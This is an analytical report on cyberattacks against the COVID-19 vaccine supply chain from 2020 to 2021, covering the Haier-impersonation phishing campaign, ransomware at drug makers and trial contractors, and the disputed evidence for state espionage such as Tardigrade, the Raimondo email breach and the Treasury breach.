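The emails referred to the Cold Chain Equipment Optimisation Platform, a programme of Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, a public-private partnership that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines. Gavi set up the platform in 2015 because many countries lacked working equipment to keep vaccines cold. It pledged $250 million for 2016 to 2020, to invest jointly with 55 countries, according to its internal audit, *Cold Chain Equipment Optimisation Platform (CCEOP)* (2023). *A Tale of 2 Countries* (2022), a journal article about the programme in Guinea and Kenya, says the money was meant to equip more than 63,000 health facilities.

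UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys the refrigerators, and by the end of 2022 it had bought 74,080 of two types. Ice-lined refrigerators run on mains or generator power, and their ice keeps the vaccines cold when the power fails. The other 42,888 run directly on solar panels and suit places without reliable electricity.

The platform was designed for routine immunisation, mainly of children. It became relevant to COVID-19 because Gavi also helped create Covax, the international scheme for supplying poorer countries with COVID-19 vaccines. Frank Bajak of the Associated Press reported in *Phishing ploy targets COVID-19 vaccine distribution effort* (2020) that Gavi and the UN had sped up their spending on cold-chain equipment to prepare for those vaccines.

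The sender of the emails posed as an employee of Haier Biomedical, a Chinese company that supplies refrigerators to the programme. IBM thought the attackers had probably chosen Haier because it was "purported to be the world's only complete cold chain provider". That description comes from Haier's own marketing, according to Law360's *DHS, IBM Warn Of Phishing Bids Targeting Vaccine Delivery*. Gavi's audit lists seven suppliers in 2022, with Haier second at 31 per cent of the units bought, behind B Medical at 38 per cent.

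Haier was still a good company to impersonate because others in the trade would know it, and a salesperson has good reason to open a request for a quotation from a large manufacturer. A big aid programme also gave Haier a plausible reason to write to a company it had never dealt with.

### A blurred document and a login box

All the emails IBM had found by December used the name of the same Haier account manager. Their text was also identical, IBM researcher Melissa Frydrych-Dean told Dark Reading (2020). The sender claimed that Haier wanted to order from the recipient's company and set out conditions, including advance payment for certain refrigeration units and verification by UNICEF.

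Each email had a web page attached as a file. When the recipient opened it, they saw a blurred document behind a login box, with their email address already filled in. If they typed a password to see the document, the password went to a server the attackers controlled.

The page opened on the recipient's own computer, so the attackers didn't need to put a fake login page online, where security companies could find it and have it taken down. The blurring suggested that the document was already there and needed only a password. But a careful recipient could have spotted the trick. As Nick Rossmann, IBM's head of threat intelligence, pointed out to CBS News in *Hackers are attacking the COVID-19 vaccine supply chain*, suppliers don't normally ask for a password to open a quotation.

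A New York Times article republished in The Japan Times (2020) says the attached draft contract contained malware that would let the attackers into the network. Frydrych-Dean told Dark Reading that IBM had seen no malware and that the files only collected logins. Frydrych-Dean's account is more reliable because it comes from the team that examined the files. The difference matters to the victims because malware on an employee's computer may get around two-step verification.

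### From ten organisations to 44

In December IBM knew of at least ten targets. It said they were in six countries, though it listed Germany, Italy, South Korea, the Czech Republic, Taiwan and "greater Europe". The only target it named was the European Commission's department for customs and taxation, which told the Reuters reporter Raphael Satter (2020) that it had been a target and had taken steps to limit the attack. UNICEF appears to have been another target. After IBM warned it, UNICEF told its suppliers to be more vigilant.

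Just after publishing its report, IBM found another email, addressed to a German pharmaceutical company involved in vaccine production. That email led the researchers to 50 more files, which they traced through servers that the old and new emails shared. Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva described these files in April 2021 in *The COVID-19 vaccine's global cold chain continues to be a target*.

| | First report, December 2020 | Update, April 2021 |
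|---|---|---|
| Targets | At least 10 organisations | 44 companies |
| Countries | 6 | 14, on five continents |
| Sectors | Customs, solar panels, petrochemicals, manufacturing, web development, software and internet security | Transport, health care, IT and electronics, refrigeration, metal manufacturing, government ministries |
| Recipients | Executives in sales, procurement, IT and finance; some help and support pages | Also chief executives, system administrators, and heads of logistics, human resources and plant engineering |

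The newly found emails in IBM's update date from 7 to 9 September 2020, though the update's title suggests that the attacks were still going on. IBM had shown that the September campaign was larger than it first thought, but it reported no emails from 2021.

### What the targets could reveal

The customs department is the target whose appeal to the attackers is easiest to understand. It was revising the EU's import and export rules for COVID-19 vaccines, according to the IBM analyst Claire Zaboeva, and it has direct connections to the networks of national governments. IBM feared that a single break-in there could expose important targets across the 27 member states. An attacker with a working account could also have emailed national customs officers from a genuine Commission address.

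A solar-panel maker might know the design of the refrigerators it supplies, and its order book could show which countries were equipping their clinics and how fast. IBM said the attackers might have wanted to steal such technology. It also suggested that thieves might steal vaccine shipping containers and sell them on the black market, but did not explain how a panel maker's files would help them.

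IBM linked the petrochemical companies to dry ice, which is frozen carbon dioxide that producers can make from gas given off by petrochemical plants. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had to travel at about −70°C, and dry ice can keep a container that cold. A supplier's delivery list could therefore have shown where the doses were going and when. But suppliers must have had few dry ice orders for the vaccine in September, so an attacker would have had to keep the stolen access for months.

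The German web developer was useful to attackers because of its clients, which included drug manufacturers, container carriers, biotechnology companies and makers of components for navigation and communications. Web developers often hold the administrator passwords to their clients' sites. An attacker with one of these passwords could put a fake login page on a client's real website, or write to the client as a contractor it already trusted.

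The German pharmaceutical company in the later email seems to have been a client of one of the original targets. The attackers may have broken into that target and used what they found to choose the client. However, IBM did not report that the email came from the original target's account, and it described the message as remarkably similar to the earlier ones. Both companies may simply have been on the same mailing list.

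Besides the carriers' timetables, Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva listed other information that attackers might find in the wider supply chain, such as governments' negotiations to buy vaccines, the documents shippers submit before cargo arrives, and the technical requirements for warehouses. IBM had no evidence that the attackers looked for any of it.

### Did anyone type in a password?

IBM wrote in December that it was unclear whether the campaign had succeeded, and its April update did not resolve this. Bloomberg's *IBM Uncovers More Attacks Against COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2021) noted that the company had not said whether anyone clicked on the attachments.

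CBS News contradicts itself on whether the hackers breached any systems. It first says this was unclear, but later paraphrases Rossmann as saying that at least some recipients fell for the scam, and describes the hackers stealing credentials and moving through networks as if this had happened. Its direct quotes from Rossmann describe only what a recipient would see after opening the email. Perhaps Rossmann knew more than IBM had published, but a reporter's misunderstanding is at least as likely. Even a recipient who typed in a password may have been protected by two-step verification.

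CBS also refers to the hackers' "attempt to disrupt or destroy vaccine supplies". The emails asked for passwords, and no public evidence shows that the hackers tried to interfere with a refrigerator or a shipment. Rossmann reasonably warned that intruders with stolen logins might be able to shut down a company's systems or spoil the vaccines in its refrigeration units, but this was not a finding about the campaign. A ransomware attack hit a cold-storage company that autumn, though no public evidence connects it to these emails.

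### A state or a fraudster?

IBM linked the campaign to a state more firmly in its press notice than in its technical report. In the technical report, published on 3 December, IBM said the careful targeting had "the potential hallmarks of nation-state tradecraft". In the press notice the same day, IBM (2020) dropped the word "potential" and said the campaign "has the hallmarks of a state-sponsored attack". The next day, IBM published more about possible motives, but it had no first-hand information about the attackers' reasons, according to Marketplace's *Cybersecurity experts warn of hackers trying to infiltrate vital vaccine supply chain* (2020).

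The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) repeated IBM's warning in a two-paragraph alert on 3 December. The alert, *IBM Releases Report on Cyber Actors Targeting the COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2020), summarises IBM's findings and encourages organisations in Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, to read the full report. The alert names no state and offers no evidence of its own, so it does not corroborate IBM's view of who was responsible.

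IBM relied heavily on how much the attackers knew. Zaboeva told Reuters that the attackers had made "an exceptional amount of effort" and had researched the correct makes, models and prices of Haier's refrigerators. The emails mentioned two real models, one solar-powered and one ice-lined. Most phishing takes less work than this, and bait about vaccine refrigerators would be useless against people with no interest in the trade.

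But the attackers could have learned much of this from public documents, since Gavi publishes a guide to help countries choose among the eligible models. They also had to write the text only once. Bloomberg describes the attachments as requests for quotes for a solar-powered vaccine refrigerator and other equipment. If that is right, the story has a flaw, because Haier was supposedly asking to buy the sort of refrigerator it makes itself. Someone who knew the business well would more likely have asked for panels or other parts.

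The choice of targets is also less precise than IBM suggested. Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva wrote that the solar-panel makers and petrochemical companies matched the refrigerators in the emails. The panel makers do, but a solar refrigerator doesn't need dry ice from a petrochemical company. Petrochemical companies could supply dry ice for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, but a Gavi refrigerator cannot keep that vaccine at −70°C. The attackers could also have targeted the petrochemical companies because they are large industrial companies with money.

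IBM's argument about money is even weaker. IBM reasoned that criminals would not put so much work into a campaign "without a clear path to a cash-out", but a common type of fraud offers one. A thief gets into the mailbox of someone who handles sales or payments, waits until a customer is about to pay a real invoice, and sends the customer new bank details. The recipients of the Haier emails included finance directors, purchasing managers and export sales managers, who are good targets for this fraud. Requests for quotations are also common bait in criminal phishing.

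Two outside experts saw other ways for the attackers to profit. James Lewis, who ran the cybersecurity programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, suspected they were preparing to use ransomware and told The New York Times that there was "no intelligence advantage in spying on a refrigerator". Carl Wearn of the email security company Mimecast also expected attackers to use stolen logins for ransomware, or to sell the secrets they found. He did not rule out sabotage meant to prolong the pandemic's economic damage.

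Lewis's remark is a little unfair to IBM, which thought a spy would want to know who was buying vaccines and how they would be transported. De Volkskrant's sources later said the Russian intruders at EMA were interested in the same things. This makes it plausible that a state would attack the cold chain, but it is not evidence that a state sent these emails.

The timing fits both explanations. The attackers sent the emails in September, almost three months before Britain became the first country to approve the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, on 2 December. IBM concluded that they were preparing early, as an intelligence service might. But the vaccine race had already been in the news for months, and criminals often use current events as bait.

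Joe Slowik, a researcher at the security company DomainTools, told Reuters that the emails were "definitely malicious" but probably belonged to a much wider campaign that might have nothing to do with vaccines. His view has some merit because IBM found the emails through a task force that was looking for threats to the COVID-19 supply chain. If the attackers had also sent emails about pumps to pump makers, the task force could easily have missed them and mistaken a broad campaign for one aimed at the vaccine supply chain.

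Some details support Slowik. The web addresses that received the passwords had endings then available to anyone for free. Many of their names suggested routers or mail servers, and none referred to vaccines. The longer list of targets in April, which included metal manufacturers and human resources officers, also seems to fit the cold chain less well than the first list did, though IBM considered it consistent with the earlier pattern. But all the emails that IBM described used the Haier story, including those it found by following the shared servers. Reuters does not give Slowik's evidence for the wider campaign.

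Many readers never saw Slowik's objection. An earlier version of the Reuters story, still available as Insurance Journal's *IBM Warns COVID Vaccine 'Cold Chain' Process Has Been Targeted by Hackers* (2020), includes Zaboeva's praise of the attackers' research but not the objection.

A state could have used the simple method and free web addresses. Intelligence services also use plain phishing when it works, and a free address leaves no record of a payment. But far more criminals than states work this way, and these features do not distinguish between them. A criminal group that wanted logins it could make money from is therefore at least as likely to be responsible as a state.

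The case against any particular state is weaker still. Outside experts told The New York Times that they doubted China was responsible, because Chinese hackers do not usually impersonate executives of a major Chinese company such as Haier. The newspaper inferred that Russia and North Korea were therefore the main suspects, since the US had accused both of trying to steal vaccine information. This follows only if the attacker was a state. A Chinese group, like any other attacker, might also have used Haier's name because the recipients would trust it.

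How the attackers used any stolen passwords would be much better evidence of who they were. A spy would probably read mail about contracts and shipments, while a fraudster would look for unpaid invoices. IBM published nothing about this, and in April 2021 Frydrych-Dean and Zaboeva still could not say who was responsible. They considered a state more likely because countries were competing for vaccines, which is an argument about motive. No government or security company appears to have publicly named a culprit since.

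## Which manufacturers, trial contractors and university laboratories were hit?

Nobody has shown that the Haier emails gave an attacker access to a cold-chain company, but attackers disrupted or broke into at least eight other organisations with some connection to COVID-19 vaccines between March 2020 and May 2021. Most of the evidence points to criminals who wanted money. Several victims had to stop part of their work, though none of the attacks is known to have reduced vaccine supply.

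The table includes only attacks that the victim acknowledged.

| Date | Victim | Role in vaccine work | Attack | Known effect | Suspected attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Hammersmith Medicines Research, London | In talks about testing a vaccine | Ransomware and data theft | Former patients' details published | Maze, a ransomware gang |
| September 2020 | eResearchTechnology, Philadelphia | Software for trials, some of them of vaccines | Ransomware | Some trials slowed | Not known |
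| October 2020 | Dr. Reddy's, Hyderabad | About to test a Russian vaccine in India | Ransomware | Some plants shut temporarily | Not known |
| Autumn 2020 | Miltenyi Biotec, Germany | Supplier to coronavirus researchers | Malware | Some orders held up | Mount Locker, a ransomware gang, by its own claim |
| November 2020 | Americold, US | Cold storage of the kind vaccines need | Apparently ransomware | Operations disrupted | Not known |
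| December 2020 | Fareva, Luxembourg | Preparing to fill vials for CureVac | Unspecified cyberattack | Production stopped | Not known |
| February 2021 | Division of Structural Biology, Oxford | Laboratory research on COVID-19 | Intrusion | Access to laboratory machines | Not known |
| May 2021 | Siegfried, Switzerland | Preparing to fill vials for BioNTech | Malware | Production cut at most sites | Criminals, according to the company |

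Many of these links to vaccines were weak. Gallagher (2020) reported for Bloomberg that Hammersmith Medicines Research, which runs early clinical trials, was only talking to other firms about possibly testing a vaccine. Its IT staff discovered the attack on 14 March, stopped it and restored the company's systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber gangsters hit UK medical research organisation poised for work on Coronavirus*. But the attackers had already copied files. When the company refused to pay, Maze published the personal details of thousands of former patients, only days after promising not to attack medical research organisations during the pandemic.

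Miltenyi Biotec told customers that malware had delayed some orders over a two-week period, SecurityWeek reported. By the time of that notice, the company had restored its systems and expected no further delays, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2020).

Americold runs refrigerated warehouses and transport. The attack on it appeared to be ransomware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Americold Operations Downed by Cyber-Attack*, but the company's notice to investors, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-11-16 AMERICOLD REALTY TRUST Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), does not mention ransomware. The attack happened more than two weeks before Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, so Americold can hardly have been distributing it. In *Cold Storage Cyber Custodial Care*, the US agency CISA later advised cold-storage operators to prepare for attacks, but its example was the phishing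 of cold-chain companies.

### One software supplier and many trials

eResearchTechnology, or ERT, sells software that collects what trial participants report about their own health. Its customers used the software in hundreds of trials. On 20 September 2020 ransomware locked ERT's employees out of their data, and the company took its systems offline. This helped to contain the attack, but it also cut off customers whose own networks were working normally.

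Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Disrupts COVID-19 Medical Trials* reports that researchers lost electronic access to their data and had to track patients with pen and paper. This slowed the trials but did not ruin any. Researchers can record observations on paper, but someone has to type them in and check them later, so the people running the trial have to wait to see them.

The attack became public only two weeks later, when Nicole Perlroth reported it in The New York Times. The blogger Dissent reproduced the start of her article in *Clinical Trials Hit by Ransomware Attack on Health Tech Firm* (2020). The affected customers included IQVIA, a contractor helping to manage AstraZeneca's vaccine trial, according to SiliconANGLE's *COVID-19 clinical trials hit as ransomware targets medical software company* (2020).

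Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson said that the attack had not affected their trials. Pfizer may have escaped because its participants kept their diaries in software from another supplier, Signant Health. If so, its choice of supplier protected it, and its defences were not necessarily better than AstraZeneca's.

It is hard to tell whether AstraZeneca lost any time. Its American trial was on hold from early September until late October because a participant in Britain had fallen ill, so the worst of the disruption came while the trial was giving no doses. Participants who had already received a dose still needed follow-up, and missing electronic records would have caused the most trouble there.

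ERT did not say how many customers the attack had affected or which ransomware the attackers had used, according to Vumetric's *COVID-19 Clinical Trials Slowed After Ransomware Attack* (2020). There is also no public figure for how many trials slowed down. Threatpost's *COVID-19 Clinical Trials Slowed After Ransomware Attack* mentions researchers who thought a state might be responsible, but criminals commonly lock files for ransom, and nobody published evidence that this was not an ordinary criminal attack.

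IQVIA said it knew of no stolen or compromised data from its own trials, but it was only one of ERT's customers. Two months later, IQVIA used the attack to advertise its competing software in *Defending Data Security in the Time of COVID* (2020). The article says some of the locked data came from COVID-19 vaccine trials, as BioSpace's *Clinical Trial Software Company Hit by Massive Ransomware Attack* had reported.

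### Dr. Reddy's: the plants and the trial

Dr. Reddy's is a large Indian maker of generic medicines. In 2020 it agreed with the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund, to test and distribute the Sputnik V vaccine in India. An Indian expert committee considered the trial on 16 October and asked the company to study 100 people before starting a larger trial. Early on 22 October, ransomware hit the company's servers.

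Dr. Reddy's isolated all its data centre services. The attack affected sites in India, Britain, Brazil, Russia and the US, according to BBC News' *Dr Reddy's*, but BBC News could not establish from the company whether these included factories. Rediff's *Why Dr Reddy's had to shut all its units* (2020) reports that the company closed its plants worldwide, and counts 17 in India and six elsewhere. The Hindu wrote that the company had temporarily shut "some of the production facilities". The Hindu's account is safer because the company never confirmed a worldwide shutdown.

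Dr. Reddy's chief information officer, Mukesh Rathi, expected all services to be running again within 24 hours, but the company was still restoring them six days later. In a press release of 28 October, it confirmed that the attack involved ransomware and said that recovery of all applications and data was "underway". Its chief financial officer, Saumen Chakraborty, told investors the same day that most critical applications were working and that outside experts were helping to restore the rest from backups, according to the transcript of Dr. Reddy's *Q2 FY21 Earnings Conference Call* (2020).

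By January the company had restored everything. According to a note in its accounts, published with S.R. Batliboi & Associates' *Independent Auditor's Review Report*, investigators found no evidence of a personal data breach. The company did not say in the note whether the attackers copied manufacturing or trial documents, which would matter more to a competitor or a spy.

Judging by the same accounts, the attack did little financial damage. Revenue was 49.4 billion rupees in the quarter of the attack, up from 49.1 billion the quarter before. Revenue from drug ingredients and related services fell by about 15 per cent, but managers had told investors in October that they expected those orders to return to normal, because customers had been stockpiling. Nothing in the accounts links the fall to the attack.

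There is no sign that the attack held up the vaccine trial for long. On 28 October the chief executive, Erez Israeli, still expected it to begin "very soon", with results by the end of March at the earliest. On 1 December, Dr. Reddy's (2020) announced that the trial, run by the contractor JSS Medical Research, had started after a government laboratory gave the necessary clearance. The attack might have delayed the start by some days, but the wait for the laboratory's clearance would explain the timing equally well.

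India authorised Sputnik V in April 2021, and the first doses arrived on 1 May, according to Dr. Reddy's *Annual Report 2020-21* (2021). Those doses were imported, so even a long shutdown of the company's own factories would not have stopped their production, though it could have disrupted their distribution.

The attack came only days after the trial's approval, as many reports pointed out, but this timing is weak evidence of a motive. Ransomware gangs often spend days or weeks inside a network before they lock files, so these attackers may have got in before the approval. The company's large sales also made it an attractive target for extortion, with or without a vaccine.

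### The laboratory machines at Oxford

A break-in at the University of Oxford's Division of Structural Biology (Strubi) in February 2021 attracted a lot of attention because Oxford had developed the vaccine that AstraZeneca sold. The university's Jenner Institute, not Strubi, developed the vaccine, and Reuters described the two as distinct.

The hackers reached machines that purify and prepare biological samples such as proteins. Strubi had used some of these samples in its COVID-19 research, according to *Hackers infiltrate Oxford University's biochemical systems, COVID-19 research* in Becker's Hospital Review. Oxford said the break-in had not affected clinical research, because that part of the university does none. It said it had contained the problem and notified Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which was investigating.

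The evidence came from outside the university. Alex Holden, founder of the American company Hold Security, told Reuters that the breach took place in mid-February. Forbes received screenshots that showed the hackers' access on 13 and 14 February, according to Research Professional News, and published the story on 25 February. Oxford confirmed the hack the same day, so the break-in is well established. It is less clear what the hackers did with their access.

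Someone controlling a purification machine could spoil a sample or change a setting so that an experiment fails for no obvious reason, and researchers might blame the chemistry for weeks. The hackers might also have wanted data from the machines or a way into the rest of the university's network. According to de Volkskrant's sources, Chinese spies similarly hacked a German university before reaching EMA. There is no public evidence that the Oxford hackers did any of these things. ITPro's *Oxford University COVID lab falls victim to hackers* said their identity and goal were unclear.

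The hackers who broke into the Oxford University laboratory may have wanted only to sell the access, as Paganini (2021) reported in *Hackers are selling access to Biochemical systems at Oxford University Lab*. A sale would make them criminals but would not show who the buyer was. A ransomware gang, a rival laboratory or an intelligence service could all have used the same login, so even firmly identifying the first intruder would not establish the purpose of the break-in.

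### Did the attacks delay any vaccine?

No public source gives a number for the doses these attacks destroyed or delayed. Siegfried is the best case for checking whether any were, because the attack stopped production at its factory in Hameln, Germany, where it had a contract to fill vials with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

Siegfried's monitoring systems detected malware on the night before Friday 21 May 2021. The company shut down production at various sites, cut network connections and began to examine all its IT systems (Siegfried, 2021). Two factories in Spain kept running, probably because they were on a separate network. Siegfried had bought them from Novartis only in January and had not yet connected them to its main network.

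A spokesperson, Peter Geller, confirmed that production in Hameln had stopped. The news site DataBreaches.net, in *CH* (2021), passed on a report that the factory had recently been packaging the vaccine, and CPHI Online's *Siegfried starts to ramp up production after cyber attack* also said it was already filling vials. If these accounts were right, the shutdown would have interrupted the vaccine supply.

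*Further on Track* (2021), Siegfried's half-year report to investors, contradicts them by stating that commercial filling in Hameln began on schedule in June 2021. The attack therefore hit the factory during its final preparations. On 31 May Siegfried expected Hameln to be fully working again at the start of the following week, and by 7 July it had restored full production everywhere except at a small site in Malta.

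European regulators approved the site later still, as reported in EMA's *Increase in manufacturing capacity for COVID-19 vaccine from BioNTech/Pfizer* (2021), dated 9 September. EMA expected Hameln and a Sanofi factory in Frankfurt to supply up to 50 million extra doses between them that year. Siegfried had an interest in telling investors that it was on time, but the approval date supports its account. Hameln is unlikely to have been an important source of doses for Europe in May, because EMA had not yet approved it.

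The attack cost Siegfried money. Almost all its sites lost some production, and it reported noticeable delays in its drug ingredients business, where sales fell by 5.4 per cent in the first half of the year. Patients may have had to wait for other medicines, but Siegfried did not say in its report which products were late.

Fareva's case is harder to check. The company was due to fill vials for the German developer CureVac at two factories in France, according to BioProcess International's *Fareva enhancer*. HackNotice, relaying a French newspaper, reported that production had stopped and the company had temporarily laid off staff. A newsletter from the French judicial police, the Direction Centrale de la Police Judiciaire (2020), listed Fareva as "blocked" by a cyberattack. CureVac's vaccine later gave disappointing results and never won approval, so the stoppage cannot have kept it from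 the public.

An attack of this kind can cut vaccine supply. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya halted production at the American drug company Merck, which then borrowed doses of its HPV vaccine from a US government stockpile, partly because of the shutdown. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but the attackers had no working way to unlock the files, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The COVID-19 suppliers seem to have been luckier. Several were hit before they had begun regular vaccine work, and those that said how they recovered had backups or stopped the attack early.

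### Reports of state espionage

None of the eight victims has publicly blamed a state. Governments, security companies and anonymous sources accused states, usually over attacks on victims who had confirmed nothing.

In July 2020, security services warned that Russian intelligence was targeting organisations trying to develop a vaccine in Britain, the US and Canada. That November, Microsoft said it had detected Russian and North Korean state-backed hackers trying to steal data from leading drug companies and vaccine researchers. CCDCOE mentions both warnings in its account of the EMA breach. The July warning deserves particular weight because governments endorsed it. But neither warning lists the victims, and outsiders can't tell from either how many attempts succeeded or what the hackers took.

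The evidence is weaker for the reported attack on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In March 2021 the security company Cyfirma told Reuters that a Chinese state-backed group had targeted the IT systems of Serum and Bharat Biotech, another Indian vaccine maker (Dawn, *Chinese hackers target Indian vaccine makers SII and Bharat Biotech*, 2021). "Targeted" could mean a break-in or only a search for weak points, and neither company is known to have confirmed that anyone broke in.

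Cyfirma's claim looks more certain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Indian vaccine makers* (2021), an entry in the American think tank's list of state cyber operations. The entry states that the group APT10 targeted the two companies "for espionage purposes" and names China as the suspected sponsor. A researcher who counted the entries in such a list would give Cyfirma's claim the same weight as an attack that the victim had confirmed.

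Rediff's article on Dr. Reddy's repeats another accusation, that Chinese hackers stole information from Spanish laboratories working on a vaccine. This may be true, but readers can't check it from the article, which names no laboratory and attributes the accusation only to "international news agencies".

### The Tardigrade dispute

In November 2021 BIO-ISAC, an American non-profit founded that year to share information about cyberattacks on biotechnology, warned of a much more advanced threat, malware it called Tardigrade. The title of its alert, *Tardigrade* (2021), describes "an APT attack on vaccine manufacturing infrastructure". An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled attacker who stays in a network for a long time and often works for a state.

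According to BIO-ISAC, Tardigrade was based on SmokeLoader, a program that criminals have long used to install other malware, but it was more advanced and easier to customise. It could record keystrokes, steal data and give the attackers a way back in. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), BIO-ISAC suggested that a state intelligence service was behind it and that the main aim was espionage. WIRED covered the alert the day it came out, and the US health department's cybersecurity centre issued a notice the next day.

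Other researchers soon disagreed. Vitali Kremez of the security company Advanced Intel examined the dropper, the part that installs the rest of the malware, and called it a "Cobalt Strike HTTP beacon crypted with a typical Conti ransomware group crypter", according to CPO Magazine. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for testing a company's defences, and criminals often use pirated copies. Its "beacon" runs on the victim's computer and contacts the attacker's server for instructions. A crypter scrambles a program so that antivirus software does not recognise it. Conti was one of the largest ransomware gangs of the time.

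If Kremez was right, the malware in the alert was Cobalt Strike, a common tool, hidden by a common crypter, and its user was probably a criminal. SiliconANGLE summarised the critics' view as "nothing remarkably new". The finding does not rule out a state, since anyone can use Cobalt Strike and a crypter can be passed on. But it removes the main reason for suspecting one, that the malware seemed too sophisticated for criminals.

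The evidence that the attackers were targeting vaccine makers was also disputed. BioBright, a company that manages laboratory data, pointed out that the malware would run only in specific environments, which suggested that someone had tailored it to biomanufacturing plants. This would be strong evidence if the malware checked for equipment that only such plants have. But criminals also write malware that won't run on unfamiliar computers, to make it harder for security researchers to study, and BioBright's observation fits that explanation too.

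BIO-ISAC and its critics may have examined different files. Ed Chung, BioBright's chief medical officer and a BIO-ISAC member, said the malware was still evolving and researchers were still learning about it. An attacker could have used a standard dropper to deliver something unusual. But BIO-ISAC made the larger claim, so it needed to show that the unusual part existed and that companies in other industries had not received it. The public evidence establishes neither, so Tardigrade is weak evidence that states were attacking vaccine factories.

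### Why criminals are easier to see

A ransomware victim soon knows about the attack, because its files stop opening and the attackers demand money. Customers notice when their supplier's software stops working. Some gangs, like Maze, publish the files they steal. Publicly traded companies often have to tell investors about an attack, and much of the information about Americold, Dr. Reddy's and Siegfried came from these disclosures.

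A victim of spying may never discover the theft. A company that does may prefer to keep quiet, especially if the spies took no personal data that the law requires it to report. Intelligence agencies that know about the theft may also keep the victim's name secret.

The number of public cases is therefore a poor measure of how common each kind of attack was. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of ransomware attacks become public but only 10 per cent of spying operations do. If there were ten of each, nine ransomware attacks and one spying operation would become public, and ransomware would seem nine times as common. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the difference between them is probably large.

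It would also be wrong to infer a hidden wave of espionage from how little is visible. Security companies sell protection against these attacks, and an accusation against China or Russia brings them more attention than one against an unknown gang. The espionage claim about Tardigrade reached a national magazine and a government department before other specialists had examined it.

The ransomware cases can also mislead because they may have had little to do with vaccines. Of the ransomware attacks that Cybersecurity Dive tracked between the end of 2019 and September 2020, 39 per cent hit health care. The French police newsletter that listed Fareva also reported that cyberattacks had doubled again in the third quarter of 2020. With so many attacks, gangs were bound to hit some companies with vaccine contracts by chance, and journalists then mentioned the vaccine in their headlines. The BBC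 called Dr. Reddy's a "Covid vaccine-maker", although its role was to test and distribute a Russian vaccine and most of its business was in other medicines.

Visible disruption is also a poor measure of lasting harm. Dr. Reddy's could restore its systems from backups, and Siegfried expected to make up its lost sales within the year. If a spy copies a company's manufacturing process, production may continue without interruption, but the company cannot make the process secret again.

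## Why attack a regulator or supplier instead of the developer?

There are five plausible reasons to attack a regulator or supplier instead of the developer. The regulator or supplier may hold files from many companies. It may know things that the developer does not, such as a regulator's objections, a government's purchases or a carrier's routes. Its defences may be weaker than the developer's. Other organisations may trust its emails and give its software access to their networks. Finally, discrediting a regulator also casts doubt on whatever it has approved.

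The vaccine attacks are a limited test of these reasons, because investigators have publicly identified few of the attackers. Governments did name the attackers in three cases outside medicine: Russia's 2018 operation against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the 2023 theft of the US Commerce Secretary's email, and the 2024 breach of the US Treasury.

### Information that only a government has

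Chinese hackers breached the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who oversaw American controls on technology exports to China. The administration was preparing to extend those controls in mid-2023. Emily Kilcrease, who had worked on economic security at the department, thought Beijing saw Raimondo as an especially important target because it wanted to understand her personal views (Nakashima, Harris and Menn, *Chinese hackers breach email of Commerce Secretary Raimondo and State Department officials*, 2023). Unnamed officials quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Chinese hackers breach email of Commerce Secretary and State Department officials* (2023) knew of no other cabinet member whose account the hackers had entered.

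The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, published the official account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board attributed the theft to Storm-0558, a group it considered affiliated with the Chinese government. The group got into Raimondo's official and personal mailboxes, the email of the American ambassador to China, and the accounts of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

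When a user logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data signed with a secret key, and the mail server admits anyone who presents a properly signed token. The intruders, Storm-0558, had obtained one of Microsoft's keys and signed their own tokens, so they did not need anyone's password. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it valid for almost any business or government mailbox on the service.

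In the Treasury case, the attackers stole a key from BeyondTrust, which supplied the department's remote technical support software. The US Treasury Department (2024) told Congress that the attackers had used the key to reach some employees' workstations and unclassified documents, and attributed the breach to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The US Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) names Yin Kecheng in connection with the breach, a Shanghai hacker whom the department linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China called the accusation "unwarranted and groundless", according to Fortune's *Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack* (2025).

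The letter to Congress did not identify the offices concerned. Unnamed officials told reporters that the hackers had targeted the sanctions office and the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, according to SecurityWeek's *China Targeted Foreign Investment, Sanctions Offices in Treasury Hack*. The Record's *US sanctions hacker and company allegedly behind Treasury and telecom breaches* reports that the breach affected 400 computers and more than 3,000 files, citing a Treasury report seen by Bloomberg. It also mentions at least 50 files from Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's computer, but this seems to be a mistake, since Bloomberg's own story, republished by the South China Morning Post as *Chinese hackers accessed Janet Yellen’s computer in US Treasury breach*, reports fewer than 50.

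Fortune reported that the files included drafts and notes for policy decisions. In April 2024 Yellen had warned in Beijing that Chinese banks risked sanctions if they financed trade that helped Russia's war in Ukraine, and nine months later the Treasury had not sanctioned any. Beijing could have learned from a draft or an internal note whether the threat was serious.

No company could have supplied this information. A chip maker knows what it sells to China today, but not what the government will forbid it to sell next year. The Commerce and Treasury cases are therefore good evidence that spies attack agencies for information only agencies have, but poor evidence that they do so because companies have become too hard to attack. Better security at the chip makers or banks would not have protected either department. The EMA case was mixed, because an intruder could have looked for the vaccine's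 recipe at BioNTech but had to go to the regulator for the assessors' objections.

### Many companies' files in one place

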